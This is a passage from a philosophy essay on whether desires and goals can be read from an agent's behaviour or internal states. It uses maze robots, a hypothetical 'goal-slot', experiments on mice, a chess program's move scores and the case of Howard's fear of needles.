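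Functionalists can disagree about how much of the inside matters. As Chalmers explains, Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour, whereas Lewis's may use every physical fact about the person being interpreted, including facts about the brain. Two robots could make the same moves in every possible maze, one by keeping track of where the cheese is and working out a route to it, the other by looking up each move in an enormous list. If only behaviour matters, either both robots want cheese or neither does. A functionalist who also cares how the internal states interact can say that only the first robot wants it.

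A realist about desires would agree about the robots for a different reason. On this view, a desire is a real state of the agent that causes its actions, whether or not anyone finds it useful to attribute it. Rajcic and Søgaard think people who look for goals inside AI systems are committed to something like this view. They contrast it with Dennett's view that a reason for action is the best explanation someone could give. Lewis shows that the realist and functionalist answers are compatible, since he thinks desires are real states and their roles make them desires. A realist who rejects functionalism has to say what else could make a state a desire.

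Xu and Rivera mention accounts on which an agent stores its goal in a particular place in its structure, a "goal-slot". If we found such a place in a robot, changed "cheese" to "water", and saw the robot head for the sink, we would have excellent evidence that we had found its goal. But that evidence would come from the change in the robot's behaviour, without which the slot would be just another place where the robot stored a word.

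Requiring a stored goal may also be too demanding. Rajcic and Søgaard describe research in which mice represented their progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of its goal. A realist who insisted on a stored goal would have to say that these mice had no goal, even if they searched for food and stopped when they found it. It seems better to allow that an agent can have a goal without explicitly representing it.

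Internal evidence rules out some explanations that behaviour leaves open. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's planners ignores rewards, and another picks whatever has the lowest reward. If we look inside a chess program and see it compare the likely results of its moves, we can reject the first explanation. The second is harder to exclude. Suppose the program gives each move a number and plays the one with the lowest. It may be playing as badly as it can by its own standards, or the numbers may measure its opponent's advantage, in which case it is playing well. The circuits are the same on both descriptions. To choose between them, we have to look at what makes the numbers change. If they rise whenever the program loses a piece, it is sensible to conclude that they measure the opponent's advantage, but in doing so we assume that the program is trying to win.

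If we could look inside Howard as he pulls his arm away from the needle, we might settle part of the dispute about him. Sinhababu thinks Howard's lasting desire for a long life is as strong as ever, and Finlay thinks he no longer intends to live a long life. Both could be right, since a desire can outlast an intention, but each claim about his state of mind could also be false. Sugden could accept whatever we found and still ask why the lasting desire should count for more than the fear that made Howard pull away.
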